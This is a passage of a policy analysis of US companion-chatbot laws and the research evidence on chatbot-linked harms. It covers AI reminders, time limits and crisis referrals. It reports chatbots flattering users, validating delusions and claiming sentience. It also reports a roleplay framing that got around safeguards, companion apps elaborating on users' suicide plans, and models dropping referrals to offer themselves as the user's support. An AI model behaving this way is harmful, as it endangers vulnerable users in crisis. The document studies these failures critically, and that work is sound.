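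The median age was 35, and 13 of the 185 people were recorded as under 18. About two-thirds had used ChatGPT, 15 had used Character.AI and one had used Replika. Many people who report serious harm are therefore adults using a general-purpose assistant. Most of the statutes' rules on flattery, romance and dependence do not protect them. The sample can't show how harm is distributed among all users.

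### How common are the warning signs?

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

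Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users is many people. Morrin and colleagues put its weekly users at 900 million in 2026. If the rates had not changed, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown signs of suicidal planning and 630,000 signs of psychosis or mania.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a newer analysis of real conversations, counted conversations instead of users. It found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076 per cent of them, and evidence that distortion had occurred in 0.048 per cent. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the first figure would mean about 76,000 daily. The analysis comes closer to measuring an effect than OpenAI's estimates do, because a user who shows signs of suicidal planning may have had the plan before opening the app.

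### Do the conversations cause the harm?

Distressed people may seek out chatbots. In the reports that Morrin and colleagues studied, the most common reason for use was companionship, followed closely by emotional support or mental health. Someone who is already lonely or becoming unwell may talk to a chatbot for hours, in which case the long conversations would be a symptom of the crisis.

The studies also selected their cases. People who believed that a chatbot had helped them had no reason to fill in a form about harm, and Moore and colleagues left out logs that contained no sign of delusions. Neither study had a comparison group of similar users who came to no harm. GPT-4o may have flattered such users just as often, so the rate of sycophancy in the 19 logs does not show that sycophancy caused the harm. The two studies also do not confirm each other independently, since both relied on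 the Human Line Project. Moore and colleagues do cite a separate source of cases, a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role.

The available data also cannot show whether chatbot users die or become psychotic more often than similar people who do not use chatbots, or whether the rate changes when a company changes its model. Researchers would need one of these comparisons to find an effect. The worldwide suicide rate is roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 81,000 of 900 million people would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect on anyone, and many of them would have left chat logs.

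Timing is weak evidence that changes to ChatGPT contributed to harm. Most of the harms that Morrin and colleagues could date began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory and admitted that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. But the number of users was also growing, and the reporting form opened in August 2025, when people were most likely to report recent harms.

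*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether the chatbot influences the user or only echoes them. It analysed logs from apparently the same 19 people. In its statistical model, every message that endorses a delusion raises the odds that later messages will do so, and the effect fades with each turn. The model fitted the logs much better when it allowed the chatbot to influence the user than when it did not.

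Users had a stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than it had on them, but its effect on them lasted longer. The chatbot's effect on itself was the largest cumulatively. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional, which fits with how each reply stays in the context window and shapes the next.

This is better evidence than a simple correlation because it accounts for the user's own earlier messages, but it doesn't prove causation. A person sliding into mania for another reason might say things that draw a delusional reply before becoming openly delusional themselves, and the model would wrongly attribute the delusion to the chatbot. The labels were also imprecise, since human raters disagreed with about a third of those marking user messages as delusional. As Mehta and colleagues point out, the decisive experiment would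 be unethical because it would expose people to a chatbot that might make them delusional. Randomised trials of companion use can test only milder effects, such as changes in loneliness.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one. A chatbot might start a crisis, worsen an existing one, or fail to interrupt one. Brooks alleges the first. The Raine case is mainly about the second and third, since both sides accept that Raine had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT. In the reports studied by Morrin and colleagues, raters suspected a new mental illness in 44.9 per cent of cases and a worsening of an existing one in 11.4 per cent. These figures seem to give only limited support to the first claim, because the raters agreed poorly on which illnesses were new and the form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier diagnoses. Among people reporting on themselves,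 54.7 per cent had a psychiatric diagnosis.

A chatbot's failure to interrupt counts as harm when compared with a better-designed chatbot. Compared with no chatbot, it counts as harm only if the chatbot replaced someone who would have helped. Crisis referrals address this failure, while rules on what a chatbot may say address the other two.

In the logs, chatbots encouraged delusions, self-harm and violence in people who were plainly unwell. Such replies probably make some crises worse, because users read them when they are most at risk and the statistical evidence also suggests this. The evidence that chatbots start crises in healthy people is much weaker, and nobody knows how often either happens.

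### Which failure modes appear in real cases?

Sycophancy is the mechanism with the most evidence. It appears throughout the 19 logs, and validation of delusions appears in about half of the delusion reports. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) adds a laboratory comparison of models, which the logs cannot provide. Research assistants who graded replies to delusional users described GPT-4o as claiming consciousness and reinforcing delusions, and GPT-5 as more often calming the user down. This suggests a safer design was possible. However, one GPT-5 reply both redirected a user and reinforced the delusion, and Moore and colleagues also found sycophancy in their GPT-5 logs.

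There is less evidence for long-context safety degradation. Raine's conversations fit the pattern, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. In the 19 logs, romantic messages and claims of sentience were more common in longer conversations, but they may have made the conversations longer by keeping people talking. To show that a safeguard weakened, researchers would need to compare responses to the same request early and late in a conversation, which is easier to arrange in a laboratory.

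The main real case of the roleplay jailbreak is the exchange in which Raine said he was building a character. Fiction led to harm in a different way for one of the 19 users, who began by writing stories with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character. A filter for disguised requests would not have helped, because that user was not trying to bypass a safeguard.

Almost all the evidence for persona drift comes from laboratory tests. A chatbot that starts to claim feelings may have drifted from its assistant character, but Moore and colleagues counted only the claims and did not measure drift. In one log, the user had deliberately carried the chatbot's altered personality into new conversations by pasting in the same text.

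Setzer's case does not fit neatly into any of the four failure modes. The Daenerys character did not drift. Character.AI had built the app to play characters, so Setzer did not need a trick to make this one speak as a lover.

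## Do reminders and time limits reduce harm?

Most of the companion chatbot laws rely partly on reminders that the user is talking to AI. Some add prompts to take a break, and Adam's Law limits how long children can talk to chatbots. These measures don't change the model, so they can prevent harm only by changing what users believe about the chatbot or how long they use it. There is little direct evidence that reminders do either. An enforced limit will cut a child's time with one operator's chatbots, but whether that reduces harm is unknown.

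### What the clauses require

New York's Article 47 requires a notice at the start of an interaction and every three hours, but the notice need only state that "the user is not communicating with a human", according to New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025).

California's SB 243 requires a notice to adults only when a reasonable person "would be misled" about whether the chatbot is human. An earlier version required notices to all users at the start of an interaction and every three hours, according to the California State Assembly analysis. The enacted law, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, kept the three-hour interval only for known minors, whose notice also "reminds the user to take a break".

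Oregon's three-hour notice includes a prompt to take a break, but Washington's hourly notice for minors does not (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*).

The reminder interval looks arbitrary. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists four states that require reminders every three hours only for minors, and others that require them for everyone. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) also lists failed bills, including one in Oklahoma that would have required reminders every 30 minutes for minors and one in Maryland that would have required them every hour for everyone.

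From July 2027, Adam's Law will limit a child to one hour in "a single continuous usage session" and to two hours a day across all of an operator's companion chatbots. The limits stay in place if no parent has linked an account. They can also apply to adults whose age the operator has not determined.

The law also requires usage reminders and periodic AI notices, but it doesn't set an interval for the notices. According to the text in GovBuddy, disclosures must be "reasonably calculated to be noticed and understood by a child". By January 2028, and every two years after that, operators must test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features.

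### How a reminder might help

The simplest explanation is that some users mistake the chatbot for a person and a notice corrects them. California's reasonable-person test fits this explanation, as does the Washington State Legislature's finding that chatbots may "blur the distinction between human and artificial interaction" for minors and so lead to emotional dependency.

Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, gave a different explanation in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). He accepted that users know they are talking to AI, but said that "you start to treat it like it is a human". On his account, the reminder interrupts a growing attachment, so it could help even someone who never believed the chatbot was human.

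Governor Kathy Hochul's office gave a third explanation for the same clause. Its announcement, reproduced in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, lists the notice under "Interrupt extended use". But the required wording contains no reference to time and no suggestion to stop. Break prompts and session limits address overlong use much more directly.

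### The argument that reminders could backfire

In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo criticised mandatory reminders. They argue that most users already know they are talking to a chatbot, that people may confide in it because it is not human, and that a reminder could distress someone who is isolated.

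The claim that users already know they are talking to an AI has the best support. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo found that users of Replika, an app that advertises itself as AI, formed friendships and romances with it "fully aware of its status", as Laestadius told Kokal (2026) in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real*. Other studies of people in relationships with chatbots found the same. This is good evidence that knowing a chatbot is AI does not prevent attachment. But it comes from the users' own accounts, and evidence from people who chose a product sold as AI doesn't show what a young child believes, or what an adult believes when a chatbot claims to be human.

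UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* quotes Campos-Castillo's explanation that people confide in a chatbot because they don't expect it to judge them, tease them or turn a school or workplace against them. Confiding in anyone, human or not, tends to strengthen attachment. *Tool or Companion* cites research in several countries that linked attachment to chatbots with freedom from judgment and a sense of privacy.

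The claim that a reminder would therefore make people confide more is an inference. If users already know that the chatbot is not human, the notice gives them no new reason to trust it with a secret. It would have to work by bringing that fact to mind at the right moment, and the two researchers cite no experiment in which a reminder had that effect.

The warning about distress also combines data and inference. Some users report that a chatbot comforts them and that they are sad it isn't human. Laestadius told Kokal that some Replika users had described feeling suicidal after their chatbot behaved so strangely that it broke the illusion. In those cases, though, the companion itself had changed, which may be far more upsetting than a notice from the operator.

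Their most serious concern is that a reminder could lead someone to attempt suicide in order to join the chatbot in its own reality. One young person who died had expressed that wish in a final message. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo also mentions two teenagers who used chatbots and repeatedly wrote "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community interested in moving to alternate realities. She acknowledges that other troubles may have caused both the chatbot use and the wish to shift. These cases show that some users have had such thoughts, but not that a reminder has ever prompted one.

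Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would keep reminders, but they want researchers to work out when an operator should show one and when it should wait. A notice that is harmless during small talk might hurt someone who has just described being alone, and a fixed timer would show it in both cases. New York's clause has no exception that would let an operator hold back a reminder during a crisis.

### What experiments with AI labels found

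Several experiments have tested whether people feel less supported when they believe the support comes from AI. In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, all participants talked to the same counselling chatbot, but the researchers told some of them it was human. Those who knew it was AI rated the support at 6.34 on average, compared with 7.12 in the other group, a difference of about half a standard deviation. After the researchers told the deceived group the truth, that group's average rating of the relationship fell from 7.53 to 7.00, and its rating of progress toward goals fell from 7.64 to 6.89.

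The effect was smaller for written medical advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice labelled as human 0.27 standard deviations more empathic and 0.28 more reliable than advice labelled as AI. The label did not affect how easy they found the advice to understand. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports the same pattern in an experiment where every reply came from AI and the researchers assigned the labels at random.

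Much of the benefit of talking to a chatbot remains when people are told it is an AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises an experiment in which people felt equally heard by AI and human replies when both were accurately labelled. It also cites a study of 25-minute conversations in which talking about emotions helped people whether they believed their partner was human or AI.

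These results give limited support to both sides. An AI label makes support feel somewhat weaker, so a reminder might weaken a user's attachment, or it might take some comfort from a person who has few other sources of it. However, the experiments mostly compared people who believed they were dealing with AI to people who believed they were dealing with a human. A Replika user already knows the chatbot is AI, so a reminder could have a much smaller effect. The participants also had no months-long relationship that a reminder could disrupt.

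Standard disclaimers also often had limited effect in real use, according to evaluations cited in *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026). In the paper's own experiments, people rated simulated conversations, including some in which the chatbot pointed out that it was AI. Because they were judging someone else's conversation, their ratings cannot show how a reminder affects a person who is attached to a companion chatbot.

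No published trial appears to have tested repeated reminders in a companion app. For about a week, a prototype described in *Safety Nudges* (2026) showed ChatGPT and Claude users warnings about chatbot risks. The study could not establish whether the warnings changed what people did afterwards. Differences between the study's weeks may have come from the tasks people brought to the chatbots or from knowing they were in a study about risk.

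*Safety Nudges* also raises the problem of habituation, in which people pay less attention to a security warning the more often they see it. A minor in Washington who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every evening will see at least two notices a day, or 730 a year, and the last few hundred may have little effect.

A longer experiment suggests why a notice might not address the cause of attachment. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot's effect on participants' relationships with other people depended on how human-like they found it, and people who wanted social connection were more likely to see it as human-like. This fits Bores's point that treating a chatbot as human matters even when the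 user knows it isn't. But a notice doesn't address users' wish for company. The researchers did not randomly vary how human-like the chatbot seemed, so the study can't show that reducing this perception would change the outcome.

### Who could benefit from a reminder?

The case for reminders is strongest for people unlike the Replika users studied. A child may not understand what a chatbot is. Dohnány and colleagues argue that people with mental health conditions may be at greater risk if their condition affects their ability to test beliefs against reality. Any user may be misled by a chatbot that claims to be human, and several laws forbid such claims. Laestadius agrees that a chatbot should never lie about what it is.

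A true statement from the operator has value for these users even if it doesn't prevent attachment, and it is easy to provide. An expert panel of the American Psychological Association has also encouraged developers to include such notices.

There are also reasons to repeat the message. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), a study of companion apps, argues that one warning is not enough because the apps' business model depends on long, frequent and intimate use. An opinion article in Undark (2025) calls for frequent reminders that the user is talking to an AI system with "clear limits". Both arguments are reasonable, but neither includes evidence that later reminders achieve anything the first did not.

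California's general test serves these users poorly. A seven-year-old or a person with psychosis may believe a chatbot is human when a reasonable person would not, and the clause does not require a notice in that case. New York and Washington avoid this problem by requiring a notice for every user.

A reminder's wording matters too, because many people with delusions about chatbots believe the chatbot is conscious, not that it is human. In the 19 chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, about a fifth of the chatbots' messages claimed or implied sentience. A notice that the user "is not communicating with a human" does not contradict such a message. Laestadius similarly says that a person can know a chatbot isn't human and still feel that it is "a bit sentient".

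A notice saying that the chatbot is a program without feelings would address the delusion more directly, but it is also the kind of message that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear would do lonely users the most harm. Lawmakers may therefore have to choose between a mild notice that does not address the delusion and a blunt one that carries more risk. A trial could compare the two, but Laestadius points out that it would be hard to get ethical approval for research on people in crisis. The companies already hold relevant data and could share it with researchers.

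### When do the timers go off?

The table compares a 15-year-old who talks to a companion chatbot in six separate 50-minute sessions a day, five hours in all, with one who tries to talk for five hours in a single session. In both cases, the operator knows the user's age and no parent has changed the default settings.

| Rule | Six 50-minute sessions | One five-hour session |
|---|---|---|
| New York Article 47 | One opening notice is enough; no three-hour notice | Opening notice and another at three hours |
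| California SB 243's recurring notice for known minors, until the end of 2026 | No reminder or break prompt | A reminder and break prompt at three hours |
| Washington HB 2225, for minors | A notice at the start of each session; no hourly notice | Opening notice, then one every hour |
| Adam's Law, one-hour session limit | No effect | Ends the session after one hour |
| Adam's Law, two-hour daily limit | Ends use 20 minutes into the third session | Ends use after two hours if the child starts another session |

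The heavy user with short sessions never sees a reminder that appears after three hours of continuous use. Only the daily limit reduces that user's total time, from five hours a day to two.

The length of the gaps between sessions can affect when a reminder appears. Gluck notes that SB 243 does not define a "continuing" interaction or say how long a pause must last before the timer starts again. If the gaps were ten minutes long and an operator counted them as part of one interaction, the three-hour reminder would appear as the fourth session began. Adam's Law does not define a continuous session either, so a child might be able to get around the rule by closing the app and returning a minute later, though the daily limit makes this less useful.

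A child can still get around the daily limit by using several companies' chatbots. A child who divided the six sessions equally among three operators would spend 100 minutes with each and never reach the limit.

### Do prompts and limits cut use?

The closest evidence comes mainly from research on social media and other screen use. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) reviews studies of goal reminders, time limits, lockouts and extra steps before a person can continue. These measures reduced distraction and mindless scrolling and helped some people use technology more deliberately, but they also caused annoyance and frustration. The review reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so a legislature can't use it to estimate how many minutes a break prompt would save.

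Chen and Gero also tested six chatbot obstacles on 24 people doing short writing tasks. One hid the chatbot's reply again after 15 seconds. All six made the tasks slower and more demanding, and participants changed how they worked to cope. The researchers considered making people wait much longer for a reply but rejected the idea because it risked feeling punitive. They thought long delays might suit a product whose users need help to stop.

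This evidence is a weak guide to break prompts in companion apps. People often scroll out of habit, so an interruption can make them notice what they are doing. Someone who opens a companion app for company has usually chosen to, and can dismiss a prompt and carry on. A child who feels attached to the chatbot may have the strongest reason to dismiss it.

A hard limit does not depend on the child's agreement, so it is more likely than a reminder to reduce use. It could also cut off a child at a bad moment. Sewell Setzer died after five days without his phone, moments after he got back to the Daenerys character. One case cannot show that separation from the chatbot contributed to his death, but it is a reason to study how dependent users react to a lockout. The time-limit clause in Adam's Law has no exception for a child in distress, although the operator's crisis protocol still applies.

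It is also unclear how much harm depends on time spent with a chatbot. The Character.AI survey by Zhang and colleagues could not separate the effects of heavy use from the unhappiness that may lead to it. Guingrich and Graziano's participants used a chatbot for only ten minutes a day, so their trial provides little evidence about the difference between two hours a day and five.

Adam Raine averaged 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT in March 2025. A two-hour limit would have removed nearly half of that time, if it had applied to him and he had not gone elsewhere. It might also have kept some conversations shorter, which matters because safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. But the exchange in which he said he was building a character took only a few messages. A time limit gives a chatbot fewer opportunities to produce a dangerous reply but does not make the replies within the two hours safer.

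## Do crisis referrals work?

Every companion law except Article 48 requires crisis protocols, which are meant to help when a user seems suicidal. A referral can prevent a death only if the user gives a sign of risk, the system detects it and shows a referral, the user acts on it, and the rest of the conversation does no harm. General-purpose assistants are now good at showing referrals when a user mentions suicide outright. In tests, chatbots fail much more often when the signs are indirect, when the product is a companion app, or when the user declines the referral.

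### What the laws require at each step

The basic clause in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires the operator to refer a user who "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm" to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) point out in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* that this law and New York's Article 47 cover only such expressions, and so miss distress that emerges indirectly and gradually.

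| Law | Signs covered | Standard for detection | Referral | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Suicidal thoughts, self-harm | "Evidence-based methods" | Hotline or text line | Protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Suicidal thoughts or intent, self-harm | "Evidence-based methods" | 988, the national crisis line, or a youth line for under-25s | Further intervention if the user continues to express suicidal thoughts |
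| Hawaii SB 3001 | Suicidal thoughts, self-harm | "Evidence-based methods" | "Reasonable efforts" to refer | Measures against posing as human to a user seeking crisis help |
| Washington HB 2225 | Suicidal thoughts, self-harm, eating disorders | "Reasonable methods" | Automated or through a person | Measures against content that encourages or describes self-harm |
| Adam's Law | Suicide and self-harm among under-18s | None stated | Crisis service; in imminent danger, a parent or a direct helpline connection | Measures against encouraging self-harm |

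Washington State's law covers eating disorders, so it applies to a teenager who describes starving herself but never mentions suicide. But the only services it names are a suicide hotline and a crisis text line, which may not be what she needs.

Tobey and colleagues mention "evidence-based methods" only in connection with Hawaii, but the phrase also appears in the California and Oregon laws. None of the three defines it. In California's law, it appears in the section on annual reports and refers to "measuring" suicidal ideation, so an operator could argue that it governs the statistics and not the live detector. The Hawaii Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) includes it among the operator's main safety duties.

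Operators also lack an agreed test of whether a method works. Bentley, Belli and colleagues wrote in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (June 2026) that the field had no validated, automated benchmark for chatbot safety in mental health. Clinicians have validated questionnaires, but these rely on direct questions, whereas a chatbot's detector has to interpret whatever the user writes.

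### Does the system notice the signs?

Chatbots have long had the most trouble with questions of intermediate suicide risk. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a 2025 RAND study in which three chatbots responded consistently to questions of very high or very low risk but unpredictably to those in between. Gemini even declined to say how many Americans die by suicide each year. Newer models have replaced the ones in that study, but they still have trouble with indirect signs of risk.

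Peart and colleagues tested what happens when risk emerges from small remarks. They worked with three community mental health support workers to write a 21-turn conversation in which a user asks for everyday help, such as a reply to a friend or an idea for dinner. They added five cues of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, at three levels of severity. In the depression version, the user mentions sleeping badly, eating little and withdrawing from people. The cues all came in the last message in some conversations and were spread over the 21 turns in others. The support workers decided what counted as a good reply, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside and dealing with the user's safety first.

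| Model | Met the standard, cues together | Met the standard, cues spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers expected almost the same response either way. The models' lowest scores somewhat exaggerate the problem. GPT-5.5 still suggested some kind of support in 71 per cent of the spread-out conversations, though usually less firmly than the support workers wanted. The researchers scored only the reply at turn 21, so a chatbot that had suggested help at turn 6 got no credit for it. They also tested the models without the classifiers, memory and system prompts that operators add.

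None of the five cues stated a crisis, such as a plan to die, so an operator whose chatbot missed all of them would probably still comply with California's clause.

*Beyond the Flag* (2026) reports that apps dealing with suicide-related content rely mainly on large AI companies' moderation tools to detect it. The specialised system in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) caught 91 per cent of conversations with a self-harm risk and raised almost no false alarms. It was less accurate on individual turns, catching only 57 per cent of the unsafe ones. Its first alarm came at the same turn as the human raters' in 55 per cent of unsafe conversations. Raters can reasonably disagree about when a risk begins, so not every mismatch is an error, but a late alarm delays the referral.

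Little is known about how well detectors work in the products people use. In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) found virtually no research on real-time detection in consumer chatbots. The four researchers, who work at the crisis service Crisis Text Line, also found that chatbots miss risk most often when users express it indirectly, ambiguously or over several messages, as adolescents tend to do.

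Warning signs can also be spread over days or weeks, and the two laws on chatbots' behaviour toward minors differ on whether chatbots can use earlier ones. Adam's Law turns off persistent memory for children by default but exempts information needed for the child's safety, according to the text in GovBuddy. The New York State Senate text of Article 48 bans the use of older personal information, including what a minor has said about their health or well-being, and has no such exemption. Read literally, this would prevent OpenAI from using its short notes on earlier warning signs to protect a suicidal 15-year-old in New York. Article 47 still requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts, and a court might give that duty priority, but the text does not settle the conflict.

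### How many alarms would be false?

When real cases are rare, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that 15 in every 10,000 conversations involve a user at risk of suicide, and that a detector flags 90 per cent of those conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99 per cent of the others alone (its specificity).

- True alarms: 15 × 0.90 = 13.5
- Missed cases: 15 − 13.5 = 1.5
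- False alarms: 9,985 × 0.01 = about 100

Only about one alarm in eight is true. The figure of 15 in 10,000 is based on OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. The share of conversations that show such signs could well be lower, which would make the proportion of false alarms higher.

Improving specificity helps most. At 99.9 per cent specificity, the same detector would raise about ten false alarms, and more than half of its alarms would be correct. But showing that a detector is this good requires a very large test. If it raised no false alarms in 300 safe conversations, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.

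The harm from a false alarm depends on how the operator responds. Showing a hotline number to someone who doesn't need it briefly irritates them, while telling parents that their child may be about to die frightens the family and exposes a private conversation.

Adam's Law reserves parent alerts for a "credible and imminent threat". That standard is sensible, but it makes true cases even rarer. If a tenth of the at-risk conversations in the illustration met it, the same detector would produce 1.35 true alarms and 100 false ones, so about one alarm in 75 would be true. Operators therefore shouldn't pass a classifier's alarms straight to parents. They need a second check, such as a human reviewer, or a stricter threshold, which would miss more children.

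A correct alert can also do harm if the parent is part of the danger. The law bars operators from alerting a parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child, but an operator may have only the chat to judge by. Zuromski and colleagues note that research has not adequately addressed how to identify homes where this risk exists. They also list fear of parental notification among the reasons suicidal young people avoid seeking help. Adam's Law requires operators to warn children with linked accounts that a parent may hear of a risk, and to tell them when an alert goes out. These notices are fair to the child, but they may lead some children to stop confiding in the chatbot or to use an account their parents don't know about.

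There is still a good case for alerting parents, who can stay with a child and get them to a doctor, as a chatbot cannot. But the law does not guarantee that a parent will hear in time. Even when the accounts are linked, the operator may connect the child directly to a crisis helpline instead of alerting the parent. The operator is required to notify a parent, where practicable, only once it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

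Detection also reduces every user's privacy. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that operators may have to monitor conversations and keep sensitive information about users' mental health.

### Does a referral appear?

When a user explicitly expresses suicidal thoughts, a general-purpose chatbot almost always recommends outside help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026. The opening statements ranged from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. In 99.7 per cent of conversations, the first reply recommended outside help, and nearly all of these replies named a specific service.

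Companion apps did far worse than general-purpose chatbots in the most direct comparison so far. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested Replika and three Character.AI characters (a best friend, a bully and a therapist) alongside GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The researchers, most of them at Singapore's media and technology regulator, used the products' public interfaces.

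A language model played six users, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. Each user had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with an explicit plan. A second language model scored the resulting 960 conversations of 20 turns each.

| Stage of crisis | Companion apps: conversations with a referral | General assistants: conversations with a referral |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 5.4% | 82.9% |
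| Suicidal planning | 17.9% | 96.7% |

The gap is too large for small scoring errors to explain. But the simulated users were Singaporean, so the test does not show what someone in New York or California would have seen. The researchers scored the chatbots' turns, so they might not have counted a banner outside the chat. If the apps treated New York users the same way, that would be hard to reconcile with Article 47, which had been in force for months when the researchers collected the conversations.

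In one conversation with Character.AI's best-friend character, the user described planning his suicide for many turns before a content filter interrupted at turn 18. The app never showed a crisis referral, and when the conversation resumed, the character kept elaborating on the plan.

### Do people act on referrals, and do hotlines help?

Most people probably don't act on crisis referrals. Nepal and colleagues cite research showing that only a minority of people who see crisis-line information while searching online about suicide go on to call. People with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help. Zuromski and colleagues describe interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis. None reported using a crisis line, although the chatbots had referred them to one, and some found the referral distressing. These interviews can't establish how often people follow referrals,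 and no study has measured this among young people. Chatbot companies have data on who clicks referral links but have not published it.

Even a call from a clinician often fails to reach the person. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, studied adults using Sona, a mental-health chatbot whose clinicians phoned anyone who triggered an alert. In the first phase, all the alerts came from a screening questionnaire because the system did not yet monitor the chats. The first call came about 11 minutes after an alert, on average. The clinicians reached 25 of 81 people in the first phase and 73 of 172 in the second, after adding text messages. These users had agreed to take part in a study, and the app had told them that someone might call. Users of an ordinary companion app would have less reason to answer.

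The direct connection in Adam's Law at least saves users from having to find and dial a number. Zuromski and colleagues suggest going further with a "warm handoff", in which the chatbot connects the user to a human counsellor in real time. No one has tested whether this gets more people to accept help.

The evidence is more encouraging for people who do make contact. The same review found that text-based crisis services reduce distress in the short term and that young people find them helpful, but the evidence is too limited to show whether they reduce suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (2026) cites a study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that linked the launch of 988 to 11 per cent fewer youth suicide deaths than projected, or nearly 4,400 fewer. Lines for Life runs a youth crisis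 line and campaigned for Oregon's law, but the study appeared in a leading medical journal. Its main weakness as evidence for chatbot referrals is that it compares actual deaths with a projection, so other changes during those years could have contributed to the difference. The result also concerns a national service rather than referrals from chatbots.

Still, referrals take only a few lines of text and could help many people, even if critics are right that they are inadequate. At the rates and user numbers discussed earlier, about 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week would show signs of suicidal planning. If one in a hundred acted on a referral, 13,500 people would contact a crisis service every week. That uptake is hypothetical, but even a much smaller one could save lives, which is a good reason to require referrals. A referral alone is not a sufficient response, however, and Zuromski and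 colleagues call it a bare minimum.

### What happens after the referral?

OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, so the replies that follow a referral matter too. Nepal and colleagues tested those replies by having the simulated user refuse help up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you".

Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through an average of 9.94 user refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 stopped after an average of 0.01. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped sooner. Chatbots that stopped early were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. One Claude model replied to a refusal, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere."

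How often a chatbot repeats a referral is a poor measure of safety on its own. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral after a user refused help, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated it constantly, but once the user had changed the subject, it asked about safety in only 0.7 per cent of its replies. Suicide-prevention training teaches laypeople to find out why a person doesn't want help, but almost no chatbot tried this. Of 8,818 replies urging outside help, 2 per cent asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. Nobody has yet tested which approach makes chatbot users more likely to seek help.

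Oregon's duty to intervene further after a referral comes closest to addressing this problem, but under the Oregon Legislative Assembly's text, it applies when a user "continues to express" suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A user who refuses help by saying only that they would rather keep talking hasn't repeated the suicidal thought, so the duty may not apply in the situation Nepal and colleagues tested. The duty would work better if a refusal also triggered it.

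The replies themselves can also be dangerous. Liao and colleagues counted harmful behaviours, such as validating hopelessness, glorifying suicide or helping with a plan. They found at least five instances in 77 per cent of Replika conversations and in 85 to 93 per cent of those with the Character.AI characters, compared with 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.5. In one Replika conversation, the simulated widow said she was about to carry out her plan, and the app replied as if wishing her good night.

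Recognising the danger did not prevent harmful replies. Grok 4.3 recognised the risk in 85 per cent of its conversations, yet 82.5 per cent contained at least five harmful instances. The rules against content that encourages self-harm address part of this problem but don't clearly cover replies in which a chatbot calls a wish to die understandable and offers its own company instead of a doctor's.

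### What does a count of referrals measure?

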